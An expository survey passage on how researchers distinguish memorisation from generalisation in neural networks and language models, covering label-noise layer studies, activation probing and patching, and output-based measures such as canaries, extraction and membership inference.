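# Memorisation and generalisation in language models, studied through their internal activations

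## What memorising and generalising mean inside a network

A language model is a neural network that learns from text, usually by predicting the next word; with some further training it can also sort texts into categories. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs match the training data. The network can achieve this by learning a rule that also works on new text, which is generalisation, or by storing something particular about the training data, which is memorisation. The outputs often look the same either way, so researchers have looked for the difference in the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

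Suppose a classifier learns to label film reviews as positive or negative from several thousand examples. One of them reads "a wonderful film", but somebody has flipped its label to negative. Many other reviews containing "wonderful" are labelled positive. No rule that works for those reviews gives "negative" for this one, so the classifier can fit the flipped label only by storing the exception, while still handling the other reviews by rule. Networks readily store such exceptions. Feldman notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that they typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training data even when their accuracy on new data is only 50 to 80%. The same training methods exceed 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when the labels are completely random.

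If a network reproduces a flipped label from its training data, researchers can tell that it memorised the example. With most correct answers, they can't tell whether the network memorised or generalised. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) used flipped labels on twelve text-classification tasks, including film reviews.

### Four things called memorisation

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found that many works use "memorisation" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". Under one definition in their survey, a passage is memorised whenever the model's top guess for the next word is correct. They point out that this is simply accuracy. An answer that the model derived by rule would therefore also count as memorised.

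Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a training text word for word. The usual test is to give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage exactly. A passage that passes is called "k-extractable", where k is the number of words or word pieces in the opening.

In example-level memorisation, the network stores the label of one training example, as it did with "a wonderful film". The label may be wrong, as it is here, or right but unpredictable from the rest of the data.

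In heuristic memorisation, a network learns a shortcut. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, created one by choosing training film reviews in which adjectives such as "good" and "awful" matched the label. A classifier can label these reviews from the adjectives alone, without storing any individual review, but it then fails on reviews where the adjective doesn't match the verdict.

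Factual memorisation is harder to define. A model that has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France can produce it in answer to differently worded questions, which already requires some generalisation. A correct answer also does not prove that the model stored the fact. In *SoK*, a taxonomy of memorisation in large language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) describe a model whose training data state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at a certain university. Asked where A studies, the model may answer correctly even though no document stated the answer. They acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorising and generalising, and roughly define memorisation as learning with only a little generalisation.

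These four place different demands on a network. A verbatim passage is a long chain of next-word predictions, a flipped label is a single exception to a rule that otherwise holds, and a shortcut is a simple rule that thousands of examples share. There is little reason to expect them to leave the same traces. Bansal and colleagues found that neurons behave more alike in networks that have learned a shortcut, but more diversely in networks that have stored individual labels. Studies also disagree about where in a network memorisation takes place. In the literature that Dankers and Titov reviewed, work on mislabelled images mostly pointed to the later layers and early work on verbatim text to the lower ones, while studies of facts variously pointed to lower, middle and final layers. Those studies also used different models and methods, so the kind of memorisation may not explain the disagreement.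 Even so, a finding about flipped labels can't be assumed to hold for the other kinds until somebody checks.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It also takes in information about each token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the small models that many studies use and several times as many in large ones.

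Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls its value at a given layer the hidden state. If each word in the review "a wonderful film" is one token, there are three hidden states at every layer. The one at "film" changes from layer to layer as each layer adds to it.

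Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) do the adding. Attention heads carry information between positions, so a head working at "film" can bring in information from "wonderful". In models that predict the next token, heads have access only to the current and earlier positions, whereas BERT, an older model that still appears in much of this research, uses the text on both sides. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token position independently (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). An MLP working at "film" can therefore use information about "wonderful" only if attention has already brought it there.

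An MLP consists of neurons, and a neuron's effect shows the difference between activations and weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the contribution of one neuron to the hidden state as a product:

contribution = activation × the neuron's row of output weights

The row of weights is fixed once training ends, but the activation is a single number that depends on the input. It may be large for "a wonderful film" and near zero for "a dull film". A final step converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for every possible next token or, in a classifier, every label.

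The distinction matters for memorisation because only the weights remain after training, so whatever a model retains of its training data must be in them, as Hartmann and colleagues observe. Activations exist only while the network processes an input. Researchers who study activations therefore observe the network using what it stored, and have to infer how the weights store it.

### Reading, intervening and following gradients

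The simplest way to study a network from inside is to record its activations and look for patterns, without changing anything. A researcher can compute statistics, such as how much a neuron's activation varies across many inputs (entropy) or how well one neuron's activation predicts another's (mutual information). A researcher can also train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the hidden state as input. To probe for memorisation in the film-review network, a researcher would run the network on a mixture of flipped and clean training reviews, save the hidden states at, say, layer 6, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on reviews held out from its own training, the hidden states at layer 6 contain information about which reviews were flipped.

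A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, wrote that early work had largely assumed that it did. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Similarly, the examples that networks memorise in ordinary data tend to be unusual, so a probe for memorisation may be detecting odd phrasing instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should be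 used only to generate hypotheses, which other methods, chiefly interventions, must then confirm.

Researchers intervene by changing something inside the network and watching the output. Ablation is an intervention that switches a part off. For example, a researcher can set a neuron's activation to zero and see whether the classifier goes back to labelling "a wonderful film" as positive. Millière and Buckner explain that this is difficult because networks spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts. If the classifier changes its label for the flipped review, the researcher still has to check that the ablation has not damaged the classifier in general.

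Activation patching is more selective. In Millière and Buckner's illustration it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is", which yields "Paris", and save all the activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin".
3. Repeat the Germany run, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved from the France run.

If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply in the third run, that component carries information that helps cause the answer. The researcher repeats this for each head, neuron or layer of interest.

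Researchers can also swap weights between networks. They can train the film-review network twice from the same starting point, once with the flipped labels and once with the original ones, then replace layer 3 of the first network with layer 3 of the second. If "a wonderful film" now comes out positive while the clean reviews keep their labels, layer 3 was probably important for the memorised label, though Dankers and Titov, who used such swaps, warn that even this result is no guarantee.

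Gradients lie somewhere between the two approaches. The gradient of an error with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes slightly. One calculation gives the gradients for every weight in the network, so a researcher can use them to estimate which layers would have to change most for the network to forget a flipped label. This takes little computation, but it describes only very small changes, and it is less useful once memorisation is complete, because the gradients on an example are close to zero when the network fits it almost perfectly. Dankers and Titov therefore had to use gradients from an earlier point in training, and found that their size was not a reliable guide to the right layers.

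### Why memorising is not the opposite of generalising

Machine-learning courses generally teach the two as opposites, Feldman and Zhang remarked in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Feldman had argued the year before that for many kinds of data the best possible accuracy on new cases requires memorisation. His definition of it compares two sets of training runs. For a training method A, a dataset S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

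mem(A, S, i) = P(model outputs yᵢ for xᵢ after training on S) − P(model outputs yᵢ for xᵢ after training on S without example i)

Suppose the film-review network outputs "negative" for "a wonderful film" in 98% of training runs that include the flipped review and in 3% of runs that leave it out. The score is the difference, 0.95, and the label is memorised. The review "terrible film" with the label "negative" would score about zero, because the network can predict that label from the other reviews.

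The argument starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, which differ in species, pose and lighting. A few are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some of the rare subpopulations appear exactly once. If the network cannot work out the label of such a singleton from the other data, it must memorise the label or get it wrong. Memorising helps if the subpopulation makes up roughly 1/n of the data distribution, because new members will appear in the test data, but it does not help if the singleton is an outlier. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so to benefit from the useful singletons, a learner must memorise the useless ones too.

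Feldman proves a lower bound on the cost of refusing:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted

Here τ₁ is in effect the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. For Zipf's distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, τ₁ is about 0.47/n with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. For comparison, the lowest achievable error with ten classes is about 15%.

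The theorem does not support memorising the flipped review from the start of this section. Feldman says that memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary and can do harm when it has many correctly labelled neighbours, and "a wonderful film" has plenty. Flipping labels is the cleanest way for experimenters to produce memorisation, but the theory does not show that this kind is useful, and it may look different inside the network from the storing of a rare but genuine case.

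To test how much the long tail matters in real data, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 ImageNet models on random 70% subsets and compared, for each image, the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Measuring memorisation directly from its definition would have taken millions of training runs. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost by removing a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang found better evidence by searching for individual pairs of training and test images. They identified 1,462 test images, 2.92% of the test set, that depended markedly on a memorised training image of the same class, and 1,298 of those depended on just one.

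Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on text, estimating the memorisation scores from gradients. In a standard set of film-review sentences, the most memorised negative ones were full of praise, such as one that begins with "tremendous promise" and then criticises the screenplay, while "A mess" had a memorisation score of zero. Removing the most memorised 30% of training examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it amounts to about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

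Memorising can also harm generalisation. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) consider pictures of cows and camels in which 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A network learns the background first, because in their set-up it is the easier cue. At that stage it still misclassifies the exceptions, such as cows on sand. If it can tell pictures apart only by animal and background, the remaining error forces it to learn the animal. But if every picture also has some random detail of its own, the network can use those details to memorise the exceptions. Its training error then falls to zero, leaving no error to make it learn what a cow looks like. They prove this for a linear model, under conditions that include a strong shortcut and many example-specific features.

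The two results differ in what the network stores, so they don't conflict, even though cows on sand are a rare subpopulation in Feldman's sense. Feldman assumes that fitting one member of a subpopulation improves predictions for the other members. In Bayat and colleagues' model, the stored details are noise that other images of cows on sand do not share. A memorisation score cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the predicted label depended on the example being in the training data.

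## Late layers and label noise in image classifiers (2017–2023)

A memorisation score also doesn't identify where in the network the label is stored. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, and most of them used a method from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). In that paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on photographs after replacing every label with a random one. No rule connected the pictures to their labels, but the networks fitted the labels anyway. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with about 1.65 million parameters got 100% of the random training labels right and 9.78% of the test labels, which is no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 100% and 85.75%.

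This was hard to reconcile with the theory of the time. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if networks generalised because they could only represent simple rules, they should have failed to fit random labels. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, did not explain why networks generalised either. The CIFAR-10 network reached 89.05% test accuracy with two forms of regularisation and 85.75% without them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than the network had.

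Random labels became the standard tool partly because memorisation was hard to define. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) offers no formal definition and studies the intuitive notion by training networks on random data. Feldman's later definition is precise but takes a great deal of computation to apply. Researchers who randomise the labels know in advance which examples are memorised. They can compare two networks that differ only in their labels, with the same pictures, architecture and training method, and they can choose how many labels to corrupt. When Zhang and colleagues gradually raised the proportion of corrupted labels, test error rose steadily, so the networks were still learning from the correct labels while memorising the false ones.

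*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels can help it learn a new task afterwards, but can also hurt, because the later layers become too specialised. Wei and colleagues describe a related effect, "benign memorisation", in which a network trained on random labels and altered copies of the pictures still learns useful features.

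### Comparing whole networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled ones. They switched off more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training data. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the output of one filter applied across the image. Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised, though it did not always fall faster with a higher proportion of shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected the faster fall because storing labels one by one should take up more of a network's capacity than learning a rule, so removing a random unit is more likely to do damage.

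To check that the effect did not depend on false labels, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood the ablations better than the five that generalised worst. So networks that memorise differ internally from networks that generalise. But the experiment can't show at what depth they differ, because the researchers ablated only the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

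In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues estimated the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the hidden states at each layer of a network. A layer may have thousands of neurons while its hidden states all lie close to a curved surface of a few dozen dimensions. The estimate uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, which tend to be more nearly equal when there are more dimensions. In trained networks the dimension rose at first and then fell through the final layers, and the dimension in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy on new images. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) closely reproduces the profile for AlexNet, an early image classifier, with about 30 dimensions at the input, 69 at the peak and 17 at the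 output.

Networks trained on random labels did not show this pattern, which suggested that the final layers behave differently when a network memorises. That comparison matters more than the shape of the curve, since all earlier studies found that the estimates vary between layers, according to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026). But a network trained only on random labels has no correct labels to generalise from, so the comparison does not show where an ordinary network stores its exceptions.

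### Comparing examples within one network

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) compared how a single network handles memorised and ordinary examples, using a nearest-neighbour probe. At each layer, the probe finds the 30 training images whose hidden states are closest to those of a given image and predicts the most common class among them. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this prediction and all later ones match the network's final answer.

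Clear pictures had small prediction depths, while the predictions for mislabelled or confusing ones often settled only near the output. Baldock and colleagues then randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network. In the earlier layers, the neighbours of a mislabelled picture tended to vote for its original class, and the vote switched to the false label only in later layers. In a different network, later layers also overrode correct votes on some pictures it had not trained on. For 100 such pictures that resembled both their own class and another, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the network's final answer only 25%. This result can't be used directly to improve a classifier, because picking out those 100 pictures requires their labels.

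A month earlier, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, had come to a similar view by a more mathematical route. They treated the hidden states of all the images in a class as a cloud of points and measured how easily a layer's clouds could be separated. Suppose there are P classes, assigned at random to two sides, and a flat boundary has to separate the sides in a space of N dimensions. The measure, called manifold capacity, is

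α = P / N, at the point where about half of all such assignments can be separated

A high value means the classes are well separated. Stephenson and colleagues used 50 images per class, which gives a theoretical minimum of 0.04.

They randomised half the labels in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and trained VGG-16 for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They then grouped the images with randomised labels in two ways, by random label and by true class. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the true classes became easier to separate with depth, even though the network had been trained on random labels for those images. The random-label groups stayed near minimum separability at every layer. By the end of training, the random-label groups had become much more separable and the true classes less so, but only in the last few layers. The early layers still grouped the images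 by true class.

Stephenson and colleagues tested whether the late layers were responsible for the lost accuracy by rewinding the last convolutional layer of the fully trained network. They returned that layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch and left every other layer unchanged. The network's accuracy on new images recovered to more than 90% of the best it had achieved during training. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet18, another standard network, the final layer did best with its untrained weights from epoch 0.

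Baldock and colleagues wrote that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize", and credited the finding to Stephenson and colleagues. Dankers and Titov call this the dominant hypothesis in work on image classification.

### Testing which layers and neurons are needed

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, disagreed. They trained two sizes of ResNet and a small transformer on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN), usually with false labels on 10% of the examples. They first compared the gradients that the clean and the mislabelled examples produced in each layer. The mislabelled examples together contributed about as much gradient as all the clean ones, and no layer stood out. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. The cosine between them was below −0.75 in every layer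 for most of the time the network was learning the false labels, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

Maini and colleagues then rewound one layer at a time, as Stephenson and colleagues had done, but checked whether the network still gave the false labels. It mostly did when they rewound the final layers. Before epoch 30 the network had fitted fewer than 20% of the false labels, yet rewinding a final layer to a point before then barely reduced how many the trained network gave. The layers that did matter varied. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for false labels generally mattered for clean examples too.

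Layers may learn at different speeds, which would distort a rewinding experiment, so the researchers added a stricter test. They reset one layer to its untrained weights, froze the rest of the network, and retrained that layer on clean examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the false labels, although the retrained layer had never seen the mislabelled examples. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce those labels.

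The test can show only that a layer was not essential. If the false labels do not come back, the layer may have been essential, or retraining may have settled on a different solution that fits the clean examples equally well. On MNIST, retraining one layer recovered over 70% of the false labels partway through, but the final figure was below 10%. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their appendix still describes layers 4 and 5 as important for mislabelled examples, which the test can't establish.

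Since whole layers seemed to be the wrong unit to study, they searched for individual neurons. In convolutional layers, a "neuron" again meant a whole feature map. For a given image, they used gradients to find the neuron whose removal should most increase the error on that image while keeping the error on a random batch of other images low. They set its activation to zero and repeated the search until the network changed its answer. To avoid exploiting tiny quirks of a single input, they averaged the network's output over five noisy copies of the image. They also averaged the final neuron counts over more than 30 training runs.

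Removing an average of 5.1 neurons was enough to change the network's prediction for a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image, compared with 15.7 for a clean one, in tests on 1,000 images of each kind. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also did less damage to predictions on the rest of the training set. The neurons were spread over several layers in a similar way for both kinds of image. Maini and colleagues concluded that memorisation is located in small sets of neurons dispersed through the network. This could also explain why Morcos and colleagues found memorising networks so sensitive to ablation, since a label that depends on about five neurons is easily lost.

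Mislabelled images may flip after a few neurons are removed because the network's answers for them were fragile to begin with, so the five neurons need not be where the label is stored. Baldock and colleagues found that when a network settles on an answer in a later layer, the answer tends to win by a smaller margin, with a correlation of −0.70 between depth and margin on test images. Mislabelled images typically have such late, narrow wins. The number of neurons removed before the answer flips is still useful for flagging mislabelled examples. It separates them from clean ones with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 for two existing methods.

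Maini and colleagues also tried to confine memorisation to chosen neurons. In their method, example-tied dropout, some neurons in each layer are always on, and each training example has a few others that are on only when the network trains on that example. After training, they switched off all the example-specific neurons.

| Dataset | False labels reproduced, before → after | Clean training accuracy, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
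|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the clean examples that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorised those too. With ordinary dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, the network still fitted 99.5% of the false labels. The experiment shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but it is weaker evidence that memorisation is confined to a few neurons in normally trained networks.

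False labels are artificial, so Maini and colleagues repeated the layer tests on correctly labelled but atypical images, which networks usually get wrong unless trained on them. They could retrain any single layer on typical images alone and recover high accuracy on the atypical ones. The useful memorisation that Feldman described may therefore be even more spread out across layers than memorisation of false labels.

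### Why both conclusions can fit the data

Morcos and Ansuini and their colleagues compared whole networks, so their results don't really bear on this dispute. The other results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the false label "dog". At a middle layer its 30 nearest neighbours are mostly cats, so Baldock's probe returns "cat". The probe can't return "dog" until dogs outnumber cats among those neighbours. But the photograph's hidden state may already differ slightly from those of other cats, in a way that leads later layers to produce "dog". Stephenson's measure would hardly register such a difference either, because it describes whole classes. Both methods find the layer at which the memorised answer becomes visible, which can be late even if earlier layers helped produce it.

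Maini and colleagues tested whether the network can do without a given layer. It may be able to do so even for the layer where "dog" first appears. If the hidden states entering that layer already set the mislabelled cat apart, a fresh layer trained on clean pictures may bring out the same difference. Their result also doesn't rule out that the network needs the late layers as a group. If two neighbouring layers each held enough to produce "dog", resetting them one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

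The two rewinding experiments are harder to reconcile. Stephenson and colleagues measured accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues measured accuracy on the false labels. A late layer could in principle lower accuracy on new images without being needed to remember the false labels. But Stephenson's networks also had far more to memorise. Half of their labels were false, across a hundred classes, and they trained for up to 1,000 epochs, whereas Maini's networks had a tenth of their labels false, across ten classes, and trained for 50. Maini and colleagues found that the important layers change with the network and the dataset, so Stephenson's networks may really have relied more on their last layers. Baldock and colleagues expected their own results to hold beyond images but did not test this. Dankers and Titov later tested the late-layer hypothesis on text.

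## Why language-model memorisation came to be measured from outputs (2019–2026)

A language model that predicts the next word has no labels for an experimenter to flip, but it can store text. The obvious way to check whether it has stored a text is to see whether it outputs that text. Researchers have four main ways to test this without looking inside the model.

### Planting a secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted made-up secrets, which they called canaries, in training data. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network to predict the next character. They had drawn the nine digits at random, so nothing else in the data could help the network guess them. They then computed how probable the network found the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers. The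 planted sentence came first, about 15 times as probable as its nearest rival, which differed from it by one digit. The measure, called exposure, is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

Among a billion candidates, the one ranked first has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. The comparison with alternatives is necessary because raw probabilities are misleading. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second was in its training data.

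Exposure can reveal memorisation that generated text does not. After "The random number is", the network's most probable next digit was 0, but the canary began with 2, so a user who let the network finish the sentence would not have seen the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to detect such weak memorisation in fine-tuned language models. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary they planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low to recover it.

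The method needs a list of equally plausible alternatives. Such a list is easy to draw up for a nine-digit number, but nobody can draw one up for a paragraph of a novel.

### Asking for the continuation

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for memorised text that nobody had planted. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an openly released OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 passages, mostly by picking text to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that over 600 were in the training data word for word. One contained a person's name, address and phone number.

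The difference between GPT-2's error on its training text and its error on new text was only about 10%. Many researchers had assumed that a small difference meant a model memorised little. But the difference is an average over 40 gigabytes, so a model can easily store several hundred passages exactly without noticeably changing it.

A search of this kind finds only what the model happens to produce. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead prompted models with the openings of training passages. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable with four words of context if the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789" under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. By this test, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile,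 its 800-gigabyte training set.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, a setting that later studies have copied. They also computed a memorisation score, the share of continuation tokens that match the original position by position. An intermediate score is hard to interpret without reading the text, as two of their invented examples show. In the first, the patient's name in the original is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States", and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". The score is 0.7 because seven of the ten tokens match, although the name is wrong. In the second, the model gets a defendant's name right but slightly rearranges the next sentence, and it scores only 0.3 because "on trial for tax" appears one position too late.

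### Training with and without the text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues extended Feldman's definition from labels to whole documents in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). To measure a document's counterfactual memorisation, they tested how often models correctly predicted the next token in it. The score is the average accuracy of models trained with the document minus that of models trained without it. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. An old news bulletin in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than the others did. An article about new stock options, written from a template, scored 0.04 because many near-copies remained in the training data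 when it was left out.

In the 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues found that passages became steadily easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data. A text with hundreds of copies is therefore likely to be extractable, though it is also likely to have almost no counterfactual memorisation. Extraction tests are the better measure of what a model will reproduce, while counterfactual memorisation is more useful for finding out what it learned from a single document.

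The second takes far more computation, since it requires training a model hundreds of times, which nobody is going to do with a large one. Zhang and colleagues also made 60 passes through their data and saw overfitting from about the fifth. Their scores may not carry over to large models, which are often trained on most of their text only once.

### Guessing membership from the loss

Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, and counts a text as seen if its loss is below a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, an email with a loss of 2.1 counts as seen and one with a loss of 3.0 as unseen. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, 2024) describes this method as a baseline. It has the same flaw as raw probability, since a cliché has a low loss whether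 or not the model trained on it. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) cites a benchmark on which most membership tests did little better than chance.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined whether the tests were too weak. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models with up to a billion parameters. For each text, they compared the target model's loss with the losses of 128 reference models, only some of which had trained on the text. When the target model had trained once on a dataset of the usual size, the AUC was between about 0.55 and 0.70, with no steady trend as models grew. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

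Other papers report values of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues object that the unseen texts in these papers date from after the model's training cut-off, so a test can succeed by detecting differences between older and newer writing. Researchers treat both detection and extraction as signs of memorisation, but Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

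### Why researchers relied on outputs

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the "predominant" approach is to define memorisation by a model's behaviour rather than its weights. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Representation to Readout* that researchers have studied memorisation "primarily through behavioral tests". In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) describe extraction as the most common form of evidence for memorisation. These are researchers' impressions of their field rather than counts of studies, but they agree.

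Memorisation came to be measured from outputs partly because much of the harm happens there. A memorised phone number hurts its owner when the model prints it, and a publisher can sue over a chapter that the model reproduces. But Cooper and colleagues explain that a model that has memorised a book may itself count as an infringing copy, even if nobody can practically extract the text, and that a court could order the model's destruction. Plaintiffs still cite extraction studies to show what the weights contain, so disputes about the model itself also tend to begin with outputs.

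Researchers also measured memorisation from outputs because outsiders can't record the activations of a model offered only through an interface. In the 2020 extraction study, Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who can see a model's probabilities but not its weights or hidden states, because companies offered many models, including GPT-3, only in this way.

Researchers also need to know what a model was trained on. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues could name only three publicly available families of language models that came in a range of sizes and had fully public training data. Chen, Han and Miyao (*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, 2026) write that this requirement still greatly restricts the choice of models. It does not fully explain the preference for outputs, because extraction tests need training text too. But someone who knows that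 a particular book was in the training data can test a model's outputs on it without having the weights, which a study of activations requires.

Finally, output tests take comparatively little computing. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that checking the whole Pile would take over 30 years on a single graphics processor, but a random sample of 50,000 sequences took a few hours. Scores can also be compared directly across models, whereas a given neuron or attention head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. Chen and colleagues could therefore compare 20 models from six families, and found that the share of memorised sequences differed up to 100-fold between families.

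Biderman and colleagues compared what two models of different sizes had memorised from the same training data. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 95.6% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model had memorised, but these made up only 19.7% of all the sequences the larger model had memorised. A developer therefore can't use a small trial model to show that a large one will not memorise a sensitive passage.

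### Capacity, whole books and planted texts

Output measures have become a good deal more refined since 2025. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how many bits of training data a model can hold. They used the link between prediction and compression: a text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. For a text x they define

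unintended memorisation of x = bits needed to encode x with a reference model − bits needed with the reference model and the trained model together

The reference model represents general knowledge of the data. If that model can already do arithmetic, the trained model needs only slightly fewer bits than the reference model to encode the answer to a sum, so the sum does not count as memorised.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from, so every bit saved must come from memorisation. They enlarged the dataset until the total amount memorised stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, and they estimated that GPT-style models generally store about 3.6. If that holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity is about 3.6 gigabytes.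 They mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so it could store only a small fraction of that text verbatim.

That is a long extrapolation, because the models in their table of capacities had fewer than 7 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and small transformers and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. These figures are the amounts the models stored, not the most they could store. Even so, the more than fourfold difference suggests that the number of bits per parameter depends heavily on the architecture, data and training, and is not fixed at 3.6 for all transformers.

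Cooper and colleagues replaced the usual pass-or-fail test with a probability. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, took a 100-token passage at each step, and computed how likely the model was to produce the second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50:

p = probability of token 51 × probability of token 52 × … × probability of token 100

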